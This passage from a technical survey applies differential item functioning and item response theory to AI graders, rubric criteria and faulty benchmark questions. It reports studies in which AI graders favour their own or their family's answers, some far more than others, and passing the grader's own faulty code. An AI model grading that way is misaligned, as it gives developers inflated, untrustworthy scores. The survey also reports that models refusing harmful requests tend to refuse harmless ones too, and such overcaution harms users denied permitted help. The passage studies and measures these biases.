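When the analyst matches answers on the biased score, the lenient criterion looks fine and the clean one appears to have moderate DIF against the grader's own family. This happens because an own-family answer with a medium score is often a low-quality answer. It fails the clean criterion as often as a low-quality answer should, but the analyst is comparing it with answers of truly medium quality.

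More data would not help, because two explanations fit the verdicts equally well. Wallin and Huang show why with a model in which the log-odds of passing criterion j are a_j × θ + d_j + δ_j, where θ is the answer's quality, d_j sets how easy the criterion is, and δ_j is the DIF for one group. If we add a constant c to the quality of every answer in that group and subtract a_j × c from each δ_j, the model predicts the same verdicts.

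In their example, five items have a discrimination of 1 and δ values of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item has no DIF gets −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and overestimates the group's average quality by 0.8. The three items without DIF now appear to have it. Because every δ shifts by the same amount, the differences between items don't change. The analyst can therefore tell from the data that the δ values of the first and fifth items differ by 0.8, but not which of the two items has DIF.

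If we assume that most items have no DIF, their δ values should be zero, so we can choose the shift that makes the median δ zero, which gives the right answer here. But if the true values were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the same rule would clear the two items at 0.6 and flag the two that have no DIF. A bias of equal strength on every criterion would look just like higher quality.

Matching answers on total score can mislead even when no criterion is biased, because the total is a noisy measure of quality and the groups may differ in quality. Under the Rasch model, including the tested criterion in the total avoids this problem, because two answers with the same total then have the same chance of passing that criterion, whichever group they come from. Matching scores for DIF therefore usually include the tested criterion, whereas the monotonicity check needs the rest score, which leaves it out.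 If discriminations vary, matching on the total is only approximate, and a real difference in quality between the groups can appear as slight DIF. The risk is greatest for short rubrics, whose totals are noisiest.

### Purification, anchor criteria and outside measures

Purification tries to clean the matching score by removing suspect criteria:

1. Test every criterion for DIF, matching on the total.
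2. Recalculate the total without the flagged criteria.
3. Test every criterion again, including the removed ones, with the new total.
4. Repeat until the set of flagged criteria stops changing.

According to Zwick, purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can reduce it when the directions balance out. Leniency towards a grader's own family would mostly run in one direction, which is the case where purification helps. *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013), a later simulation study, contradicts the common assumption that purification always makes the results more accurate. With the two criteria tested above, for example, the first round would flag the clean criterion and keep the lenient one, making the matching score worse.

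The alternative is to name some anchor criteria in advance and match only on those. An anchor that has DIF can distort the results. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) discusses this problem and describes methods that need no anchors. They estimate DIF for all items at once, with a penalty that sets small effects to exactly zero. These methods again rely on an assumption about how many items are free of DIF.

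A developer can test a method for choosing anchors by planting DIF in simulated data and counting how many of the chosen anchors have it. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) does this with 40 anchor prompts for a comparison between languages, including in a worst case where all the DIF runs in the same direction.

A program or a person, not the grader under test, should give the verdicts on a rubric's anchor criteria. Objective criteria, such as "contains no commas", seem like natural anchors, but graders can be lenient toward their own answers even on those.

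An outside measure of quality avoids the circularity. Physicians could rate each answer as a whole without seeing the rubric, and the analyst would match answers on those ratings. If people are too expensive, a panel of unrelated models is a weaker substitute. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three strong models to decide which of two answers was better, and the panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, preferred its own answers to a rival's 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so the judge's preference does not by itself indicate favouritism. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, preferred its own answers more often than the panel did, by 41.7 percentage points.

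### Own-family preference in rubric grading

Few studies of AI graders use the term DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) and *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) both use it, but their test takers are AI models and their items are benchmark questions, so they test the benchmark and not a grader. The first applies the Mantel-Haenszel method within three bands of ability.

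The closest equivalent for graders is differential rater functioning. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at values estimated from human ratings, then asked whether a model's strictness changed with the group a comment targeted. It did in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models gave comments about Muslims more hateful ratings than the human scale predicted, while most were less ready to see hate in comments about gay people. The human scale serves as the outside measure here, so any bias of the human raters is part of it. Also, each estimate covers all ten questions together, so it shows a general shift in strictness and not DIF in any one question. (A similar exploratory analysis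 in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) flagged 5 of 11 essay graders when they moved from one collection of essays to another.)

Studies of self-preference share the logic of DIF analysis, but not its name or standard tests. They test whether a grader treats its own answers differently from others of equal quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the most directly relevant to rubrics. It tested twelve models as graders on criteria that a program could check, so the right verdict was known. One set of criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other came from LiveCodeBench, where each of 5,685 unit tests for computer programs became a criterion.

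They looked only at criteria that an answer had really failed, and counted how often the grader passed it anyway. Their measure is

ratio = (false-pass rate on the grader's own answers) / (average false-pass rate on answers from unrelated families)

Comparing only answers that fail the criterion is stricter than matching on overall quality, because it rules out the explanation that own-family answers actually meet the criterion more often.

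On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so. On LiveCodeBench, eight were significantly above 1, and the largest was GPT-5's, at 20. That ratio compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of LiveCodeBench criteria, but GPT-5's mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own code. Pombal and colleagues report similar results for answers from other models in the grader's family.

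Pombal and colleagues tested whether the result could arise because a strong model's failures are subtle and would fool any grader. They sorted the answers by how often the twelve graders judged them correctly and recalculated the ratio within each band, much as the Mantel-Haenszel method does. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four bands and was zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, the overall ratio of 6.0 fell to 1.1 among the hardest answers, with a confidence interval that included 1. Difficulty therefore explains little of GPT-5's result but may explain much of GPT-oss-120B's.

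A grader may also pass its own faulty code because it makes the same mistake when checking the code as it did when writing it. This would inflate the model's score, even though it would not be favouritism in the ordinary sense.

No program can supply the right verdicts for HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models. After removing each grader's average leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma-4B overrated its own by 10.9. Both Llama models (0.80 and 0.71) and Claude Haiku (0.90) went the opposite way, with ratios well below 1. Claude Sonnet's ratio of 0.93 was not significantly different from 1. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe flaws, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. The swollen-lip rubric's criterion about when to seek emergency care is therefore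 worth checking for self-preference.

The evidence that graders favor models from their own family on HealthBench is weaker than it first appears. Pombal and colleagues point out that Gemma graders tended to overrate other Gemma models, especially Gemma-4B. But in their results, two Llama graders and two Qwen graders also overrated Gemma-4B by 3 to 5 points, about as much as the larger Gemma graders did. Something about Gemma-4B's answers seems to lead many graders to overrate them. The evidence that GPT-5 prefers its own answers is stronger, because none of the other eleven graders overrated those answers by more than 1.9 points.

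### Comparing graders on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into an estimator. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each judged answers from all four families, two at a time and in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own output. Each judgment was a choice of the better answer, with no criteria.

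The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers can reflect answer quality as well as family preference. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers, which were the best, 62% support and the other families' answers an average of 46%, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge showed almost no gap, but Yi's answers were the worst. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

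Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers an average of 54.4%, which is 7.6 points lower than the Qwen judge's score. The Yi judge gave Yi's weak answers 49.7%, also 7.6 points above the 42.1% they got from the other judges. The gap is 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and all four gaps are statistically significant. In DIF terms, keeping the answers fixed removes the impact that the first comparison mixes with bias.

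They also used human preferences as an outside measure, on 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed. Controlling for these preferences hardly changed the estimated effect of family (from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds). The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the comparisons they saw, so some differences in quality may remain. Familiarity probably explains part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word fragment, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%.

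### Studies in which self-preference shrinks or disappears

Judges often do badly on questions they answered wrongly, no matter who wrote the answers they are judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline to account for this. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a different model, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

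Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions with a probability of 33.5%, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often, so its corrected self-preference was −7.6 points. Gemma-2-9B's self-preference on general instructions fell from 43.5 points to 22.9 after correction, so some preference remained. Across repeats of four earlier studies, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

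*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) tested for self-preference where judges had no model-written text to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the models' selections from 1 to 7 on four dimensions. In the raw ratings, one model scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others', and another scored its own 0.90 below. After controls for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06), excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With those judges included, it was 0.18 and significant, but the preference was not significant in a further statistical model that let the effect vary by judge. The result fits the familiarity explanation, since the selections contained no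 prose that could be more predictable to one model than another.

Labels did affect scores. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and told the judge that each was either its "own selection" or the work of another language model. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favored selections with this label. A developer can avoid this problem by not telling the grader who wrote an answer.

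Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no same-family preference in rubric grading. Versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese examinations and graded one another's answers. The Luna graders gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks, 0.012 less than they gave Sonnet's. The Sonnet graders gave Sonnet's answers 0.864, only 0.003 more than they gave Luna's. Sixteen of the questions had official answers, which leave a grader less room for taste than a criterion about communication does. With only 24 questions and one model per family, the study could easily miss a preference that affects only some kinds of criteria.

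These studies suggest that raw comparisons greatly exaggerate self-preference, and that what remains depends on the grader and the task. A few points of self-preference can still reorder closely ranked models.

### Length and spelling

Within each of Lin's questions, longer answers scored higher, with a typical rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74. This could reflect a bias towards length. Lin instead concludes that the better answers to a question are longer because they cover more of the rubric, since Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but earned nearly the same average score (0.875 against 0.868). That is plausible, but the comparison between models doesn't hold quality fixed. If Sonnet's answers were somewhat worse, a bonus for length could have made up the difference.

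Editing the answers avoids the problem, because the same answer then appears in both groups. Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* with 545 responses to a test of professional skills, in which students say how they would handle a difficult situation. In their scoring system, a language model extracts features from each response and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5.

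| Change to the response | Effect on the score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Repeats the whole response | −0.24 |
| Adds a sentence naming the skill being tested | −0.01 |
| Adds a restatement of the scenario | +0.01 |
| Adds a stock phrase about being respectful | +0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | −0.70 |

The restatement made responses 77% longer on average but had almost no effect on the score. Spelling errors had little effect until the text was barely legible. The stock phrase is the most worrying case because students can memorise one, although Walsh and Ivan note that it adds some content.

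These are effects on a total score for one system, and changes in individual criteria could cancel out. The same design would work for a single criterion. A developer could pad a few hundred answers without adding content, have the grader mark both versions, and count the verdicts that change. Random inconsistency should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. If padding turns 30 fails into passes and 10 passes into fails, then

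z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) = 3.2

which is strong evidence that the criterion rewards length. This test needs no matching score, so a bias on the other criteria cannot distort it. Someone still has to check that the padding left the substance of the answers unchanged.

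## What these statistics find in AI benchmarks

Reviewers have gone through the questions in some AI benchmarks and recorded the faulty ones, which makes it possible to check whether a statistic can find them. This is hard to check for rubrics, which rarely come with a list of their bad criteria. In the benchmark studies, the test takers are AI models, the items are benchmark questions, and θ is a model's ability.

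GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, has a question about a $20,000 car that loses 21% of its value a year for three years. The official answer is $7,400, which subtracts 21% of the original price each year. A model that compounds the loss gets about $9,861, and the grader marks that answer wrong. Strong models are probably more likely to compound, so the pass rate on this question should fall as ability rises.

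### Faulty questions in nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues looked for such questions in nine benchmarks, including medical exams, Thai school exams and a safety test called AIR-Bench. They took the answers from HELM, a public leaderboard with results from 40 to 91 models for each benchmark, and calculated three statistics for every question.

One statistic is a question's average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. This assumes that each result comes from a hidden, normally distributed score, with a pass when the score clears a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two questions' hidden scores that would reproduce the observed passes and fails. Unlike an ordinary correlation, its maximum doesn't depend on the pass rates, but it is unstable when one of the four combinations of pass and fail never occurs.

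Another is a standardised form of item scalability. With N models,

Z_j = √(N − 1) × (sum of Cov(y_j, y_k) over the other questions) / √(sum of Var(y_j) × Var(y_k))

The sum in the numerator is the question's covariance with the rest score, so Z always has the same sign as their correlation.

The last statistic is the correlation between a question's score and the total score, which includes the question itself. This overlap hardly matters with 997 questions, but if a rubric had twelve unrelated criteria with equal variances, each would still have a correlation of 0.29 with the total.

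None of these statistics should be negative for a sound question, apart from sampling error. This follows from the monotone homogeneity model and does not need the Rasch model that Truong and colleagues assume, which matters because the Rasch model fits this kind of data poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the Rasch model's requirement of equal discrimination on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight.

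Truong and colleagues used labels from an earlier revision of GSM8K, which marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid. Sorting the questions from most to least suspicious by any of the three statistics revealed the invalid ones faster than sorting by either of two simpler measures of disagreement among models, though each statistic missed some. Flagging a question only when all three statistics agreed gave the best early results, but flagging it when any one was extreme caught more invalid questions in the end.

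They then had reviewers examine the 50 questions with the lowest average tetrachoric correlations in each benchmark. Two medical professionals reviewed the medical exams, and a native speaker reviewed the Thai one. In the benchmark with the most confirmed faults, reviewers found them in 42 of the 50 questions (84%).

A random 50 GSM8K questions would include about four of the 88 labelled as faulty. But those labels cover only wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording, and Truong and colleagues also counted faults in the automatic grading. When they checked the first 100 GSM8K questions in order, about 30 were invalid. At that rate, a random 50 would contain about 15 faulty questions, so 42 would still be a large improvement over chance.

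Of those 30 or so questions, about 28 had grading faults, one had a wrong answer key and one was ambiguous. The grader compared the last number in a response with the official answer, so "$7.00" did not match "$7". Finding this fault required reading the models' answers, not just the question.

AIR-Bench is closer to rubric grading because its answers are free text. One prompt asks for a character who is a "bird", slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds did better. Another asks how a family restaurant can start keeping its accounts digitally, and any answer that mentioned consulting a professional passed.

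The statistics worked better with more models and more varied ones. On GSM8K, the share of confirmed faults among the top 50 questions rose as Truong and colleagues added more models, drew them from more developers, and included larger and newer ones. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Strong models probably matter most, because weak models fail hard questions as well as those with a wrong answer key.

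### The signed isotonic R²

Hardy and colleagues propose a different statistic, the signed isotonic R². For two questions i and j, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the never-decreasing function of the result on i that best predicts the result on j.
2. Calculate R², the share of the variance in j that this function explains.
3. Give R² a plus or minus sign according to whether the two results rise together.

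A question's score is its average over all the other questions, and reviewers check the lowest-scoring questions first. Hardy and colleagues compare statistics by the probability that each one ranks a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two of the benchmarks come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

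| Statistic | MMLU high-school maths | GSM8K | Five other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average ordinary correlation | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Two-parameter discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new statistic is well ahead of the last three on high-school maths, but there is little between any of them on GSM8K.

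For pass/fail questions, it turns out to be the ordinary correlation in another form. The result on i has only two values, so any function of it consists of two numbers: a predicted pass rate on j for models that failed i, and another for models that passed it. If the association is positive, the best predictions are simply the two observed pass rates, and the requirement that the function never decrease has no effect. The share of variance explained is then

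R² = Cov(y_i, y_j)² / (Var(y_i) × Var(y_j)) = φ²

where φ is the ordinary correlation. If the association is negative, the best never-decreasing function is flat and R² is 0. Hardy and colleagues also define a version that allows a decreasing function, which gives −φ². The small lead over the average ordinary correlation on high-school maths must therefore come from squaring, which gives a few strong correlations more weight than many weak ones.

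φ depends only on how often models pass both questions, one or neither, so it cannot detect a pass rate that rises and then falls. Suppose that, in the swollen-lip example from the section on monotone homogeneity, only one answer in fifty is excellent and the rest are split equally between weak and middling. The scores are then 0.08 for saying when to seek emergency care, 0.07 for listing several causes and 0.02 for naming the tablet. A reviewer working up from the lowest score would start with naming the tablet, the criterion that best identifies excellent answers, and might never get to listing several causes, which penalises them.

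Hardy and colleagues also test a version that predicts each question from the summed score. The score takes many values, so the fitted curve can level off, but it cannot fall. For the 200 answers in the section on rest-score plots, the curve for the list of causes levels off at 0.53, and R² is 0.067. A harmless criterion with actual pass rates of 0.20, 0.45, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.53 has exactly the same R², but its ordinary correlation with the rest score is 0.21, compared with 0.11 for the list of causes.

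Few benchmarks have results from hundreds of models, so Hardy and colleagues repeated the comparison on small samples. For each benchmark, they drew 200 questions and 50 models at random, 20 times, and ranked more than a hundred statistics by how well they found the bad questions. The signed isotonic R² had the best average rank, 12.7. The two-parameter discrimination averaged 19.3, Mokken's H 35.3 and the item-rest correlation 50.7. The sum and maximum of the violations from a Mokken analysis, which can reveal a dip, did worse, averaging 59.5 and 67.7. With 50 models, grouping by score leaves too few models in each group to show a dip reliably.

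The labels may also have favoured statistics based on correlations. For the five other MMLU subjects, the known bad questions appear to come only from the review by Truong and colleagues, which covered the 50 questions with the lowest tetrachoric correlations. That review could easily have missed a faulty question whose pass rate rises and then falls. The question would then be labelled good, and flagging it would count as an error.

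### Fitting curves that can fall

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a model whose curve can slope downwards, the four-parameter logistic model:

P(pass | θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the pass rate of very weak models and d is the pass rate of very strong ones. Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from questions that agree with the overall ranking. They then fit two curves to every question, one with d fixed at 1 and one with d fixed at 0. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, the strongest models tend to miss the official answer, and the question is suspect.

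They applied this method to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are factual tests, and the other four ask which of several responses is best, as a judge of AI answers must decide. The method flagged 874 questions. To check the flags, GPT-5.4 reviewed other models' arguments for and against each official answer. Excluding questions that GPT-5.4 classified as a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong official answer by this standard.

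Sorting by low two-parameter discrimination reached only 72.5%. Counting how many of the ten best models missed the official answer reached 91.5%, so most of the benefit came from concentrating on strong models. The checking also relied on a strong model, GPT-5.4, which may share mistakes with the models whose disagreement flagged the questions. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors that strong models share.

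The method also held up with fewer models, as long as they covered the whole range of ability:

| Models | Wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious questions |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Like the list-of-causes criterion and other bad rubric criteria, some of the faulty benchmark items reward following an instruction literally over serving its purpose. In several cases, the official best response met a formal constraint, but the other response served the user's request better. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on these preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel cannot tell whether it had seen the benchmark data in training or had been tuned too closely to the benchmarks.

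A falling curve does not prove that a question is faulty. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Land and Bikel assumed that its answers were correct, yet their method flagged 6 of 165 questions. On those six, weak models seem to guess, while stronger ones choose the same tempting wrong option. A still stronger model might answer correctly, so the pass rate would fall and then rise. A rubric criterion could show the same pattern if it required an insight that only the very best answers have.

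### Testing monotonicity one question at a time

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested monotonicity directly. They ranked six models from lowest to highest overall score and had each model answer every question 20 times. They then used Tijmstra and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test to check whether each question's pass rate fell anywhere along the ranking. They repeated this with three sets of six models: two from successive generations of the Qwen family and one from a mixture of families. The table gives the share of questions that violated monotonicity at the 5% level.

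| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

These percentages can't plausibly be the shares of faulty questions, since the rate on GSM8K went from 4% to 28% when a different set of models answered the same questions. The repeated answers are probably the reason. Twenty attempts measure one model's pass rate fairly precisely, so the test detects any quirk of that model, such as a small model knowing a fact that a larger one doesn't. Such quirks would average out across many models of similar ability, but six models are too few for that.

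Hu and colleagues describe their flags as a guide for review, and some flagged questions had faults, including duplicate options and wrong reference answers. One fault was in their own preparation of the MATH data. But the choice of models affects which questions get flagged. When they kept only three of the six Qwen3 models, including the weakest and the strongest, between 5% and 34% of the flagging decisions changed, depending on the benchmark and which three they kept.

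A rubric developer could make the same mistake by having a grader mark the same six answers twenty times. The verdicts on those answers would become very precise, but the sample would still contain only six answers.

### Sound questions that pull in opposite directions

The safety benchmarks show how negative correlations can arise without any faulty questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions and fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of the eight benchmarks. They compared the estimated abilities across benchmarks for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, and three factors explained 77%. They call the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

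Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

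If an analyst pooled all three benchmarks, the rest score would probably follow OR-Bench-Hard, which has 1,318 usable questions to the other two's combined 734. Flagging negative correlations would then pick out the questions about harmful requests. If the pool had enough of those questions, the analyst would flag the OR-Bench-Hard questions instead. The statistics can detect the conflict, but they cannot show which behaviour is better. A medical rubric could have the same problem if one criterion requires a warning about emergencies and another requires that the answer not alarm the user without cause.

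*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence. Hardy and colleagues also warn that their method can flag too many questions when a test measures several abilities, and suggest applying it to each topic separately.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not have found reversed questions within a benchmark, because their method forces every discrimination to be positive. They used this restriction because estimates made without it were unstable. When they split the AI models into two halves and fitted each half without the restriction, the 25 AdvBench questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. With the restriction and a similar one on the intercepts, the figure was 68%. An analyst who wants to find reversed questions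 could use a prior that pulls estimates towards moderate values but still allows negative ones.

### Benchmark compression and Guttman patterns

If models' results followed a Guttman scale, a few questions of well-spaced difficulty would be enough to rank all the models. Researchers have shortened many benchmarks with little change in the rankings, which is consistent with a Guttman pattern but does not prove one.

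Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) test that idea well in *ZipBench*. They run six models on a benchmark and create artificial models by taking majority votes among the six models' results. They use all these results to group similar questions, then keep one question from each group. For GSM8K, 484 of the 1,319 questions were enough to reproduce other models' full scores with an average error of 0.010 and almost the same ranking.

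But a random sample would have done about as well. For a model that gets 80% to 90% of the questions right, 484 questions chosen at random give an average error of about 0.009 to 0.012. This holds even if every question is equally difficult and there is no order of difficulty for a Guttman scale to use. Averaging alone is enough to preserve the ranking of models that differ by more than a few points.

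The method also does not assume that pass rates rise with ability. Huang and colleagues describe each model and each question by a list of numbers that can be positive or negative, so models with less of some quality may be more likely to pass a given question. A shortened benchmark that reproduces the full benchmark's score also tends to reproduce the effect of any wrong answer keys.

Adaptive tests are somewhat better evidence that questions have a common order of difficulty. They choose each new question to suit the model's estimated ability, which would help little if that order differed greatly between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated scores on three safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Some of this gain may come from choosing questions with high discrimination. With 50 questions, random selection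 did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The results suggest a common order with a great deal of noise, far from a Guttman scale.

### From benchmark questions to rubric criteria

Developers can apply the procedure for finding bad questions to a rubric almost unchanged. They can collect answers from many models, rank the criteria by their correlation with the rest score, and read the answers behind the lowest correlations. Reading the answers is especially important for rubrics, since most of the faults on GSM8K were in the grading, not the questions.

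The detection rates transfer less well, partly because benchmark questions have gold answers. Anyone who suspects the car question can check it by calculating the depreciation. For an answer about a swollen lip, a physician would have to judge whether listing several causes helps the user, and another physician might disagree. Without such judgements, a developer can rank suspicious criteria but cannot calculate how many are bad.

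The test takers are also different. A model's ability on GSM8K is averaged over 997 answers, whereas a single answer's quality has to be estimated from perhaps a dozen verdicts. If the verdicts have an average correlation of 0.1 with one another, a rest score based on 996 questions has a reliability of 0.99, but one based on 11 criteria has a reliability of 0.55. The noisier score weakens every correlation with it, which makes bad criteria harder to tell from good ones. Bad criteria can also make up a larger share of a rubric and so distort the rest score more. Three in a rubric of twelve would be 25%, whereas the earlier revision labelled 9% of GSM8K questions invalid.

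Finally, the typical benchmark fault is easier to detect than the list of causes, whose pass rate rises and then falls as answers improve. When an answer key is wrong, weak models rarely produce the official answer for a good reason, and strong models are marked down for being right. A correlation can detect this if the sample includes enough strong models. None of these studies reports a separate detection rate for faults like the list of causes. A developer could measure one by adding a few criteria to a rubric that physicians agree only middling answers should meet, and checking how many of them a statistic ranks as suspicious.

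## Item response models fitted to rubric criteria

In 2026, several research groups fitted item response models to the criteria of model-graded rubrics. They used the models to choose criteria for benchmarks, calculate training rewards and compare search results across queries. None of the groups aimed to find criteria that better answers are less likely to pass. The three main projects all force every discrimination a to be positive, so every fitted curve rises regardless of the verdicts.

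A practical reason for this is that reversing the sign of every a, every b and every θ leaves the model's predicted verdicts unchanged, so the analyst has to specify which end of the scale is the good one. Fixing the direction of one trusted criterion would be enough to do that, but fixing the direction of all of them assumes monotonicity.

### What a forced positive slope hides

Suppose 16 AI systems have known abilities, eight at −1 and eight at +1. Six of the weaker systems and two of the stronger ones pass a criterion. With no restriction, the two-parameter model estimates a discrimination of −1.10, which correctly reflects that the chance of passing falls as ability rises.

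*CalibratedRubric* allows only positive discriminations, and its prior puts 95% of them between about 0.4 and 2.7. With that prior, the estimate for the same criterion is +0.49. The fitted curve predicts that 62% of the stronger systems pass, but only 25% do. With ten times as many systems and the same pass rates, the estimate would shrink to about +0.16. More data would move the estimate toward zero, making the criterion look useless, but could never make it negative, which is how a harmful criterion would appear.

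### Choosing criteria by agreement and information

*CalibratedRubric* starts with a large pool of candidate criteria and looks for a small set that ranks AI systems in nearly the same order. It begins with an agreement filter. For each criterion, it counts the answers on which all the graders give the same verdict and calculates

(1 + answers with full agreement) / (2 + all answers)

The strictest version keeps a criterion if this is at least 0.80. With 15 systems, that means full agreement on at least 13 answers.

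An earlier method kept a criterion only if all graders agreed on every answer, which becomes less likely as a leaderboard grows. If three graders each make independent errors 4.2% of the time, the rate *CalibratedRubric* estimates from one benchmark, they all agree on about 88% of answers. With 15 systems, the earlier method would then keep a sound criterion only about 15% of the time, compared with about 73% for the new filter. In practice, the new filter kept a smaller share, 286 of 624 criteria for financial questions that call for a recommendation, because some criteria are much harder to apply than others.

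On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human verdicts, the filter raised the graders' agreement with people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that graders apply the remaining criteria more as people would. However, an easily applied criterion, such as "lists several possible causes", can pass the filter and still reward something other than answer quality.

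The next step fits the two-parameter model and calculates each criterion's information, which measures how much a verdict narrows down a system's ability:

I(θ) = a² × P(θ) × (1 − P(θ))

A program then adds criteria one at a time. It discounts information at ability levels that the chosen criteria already cover, so it doesn't fill the set with criteria of the same difficulty. For the financial recommendation tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way ranked 15 systems as accurately as 131 chosen at random. For financial questions about evidence, it took 28 rather than 51.

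Accuracy here means a rank correlation of 0.95 with a ranking based on a separate half of the criteria. Using a separate half guards against overfitting, but not against a fault that both halves share. If many criteria in each half reward long answers, just 49 of them can reproduce that preference.

The paper also describes a screen that removes any criterion with a discrimination of zero or less, on the grounds that its fitted curve falls. But the fitting procedure in the experiments permits only positive values, so the screen can't remove anything. The theoretical result that introduces the screen doesn't impose this restriction. The screen would be important in an unrestricted fit because information depends on a². A discrimination of −1.1 supplies as much information as +1.1, so a program that selected criteria by information alone would readily choose reversed ones.

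With the restriction, a reversed criterion usually has a low discrimination and provides little information, so the program will probably drop it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, although nobody learns that the criterion was harmful. A criterion whose pass rate falls only among the very best systems is more likely to stay in, because its curve rises over most of the sample.

*CalibratedRubric* compares each criterion's verdicts with data simulated from the fitted model, which could reveal falling curves. The share of criteria that fit badly ranged from 0.23% to 18.91% across six datasets. The signs of bad fit were clearest in the recommendation tasks, where 49 criteria could replace 131. A bad fit can have many causes, so someone would have to plot the badly fitting criteria to find out how many have falling curves.

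### Rewards based on estimated quality

Yazdani and colleagues use item response theory to calculate rewards for reinforcement learning. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, replaces the logistic curve with a probit curve:

P(pass | θ) = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The prior on θ is standard normal. An answer's reward is the most probable value of θ given this prior and the answer's verdicts.

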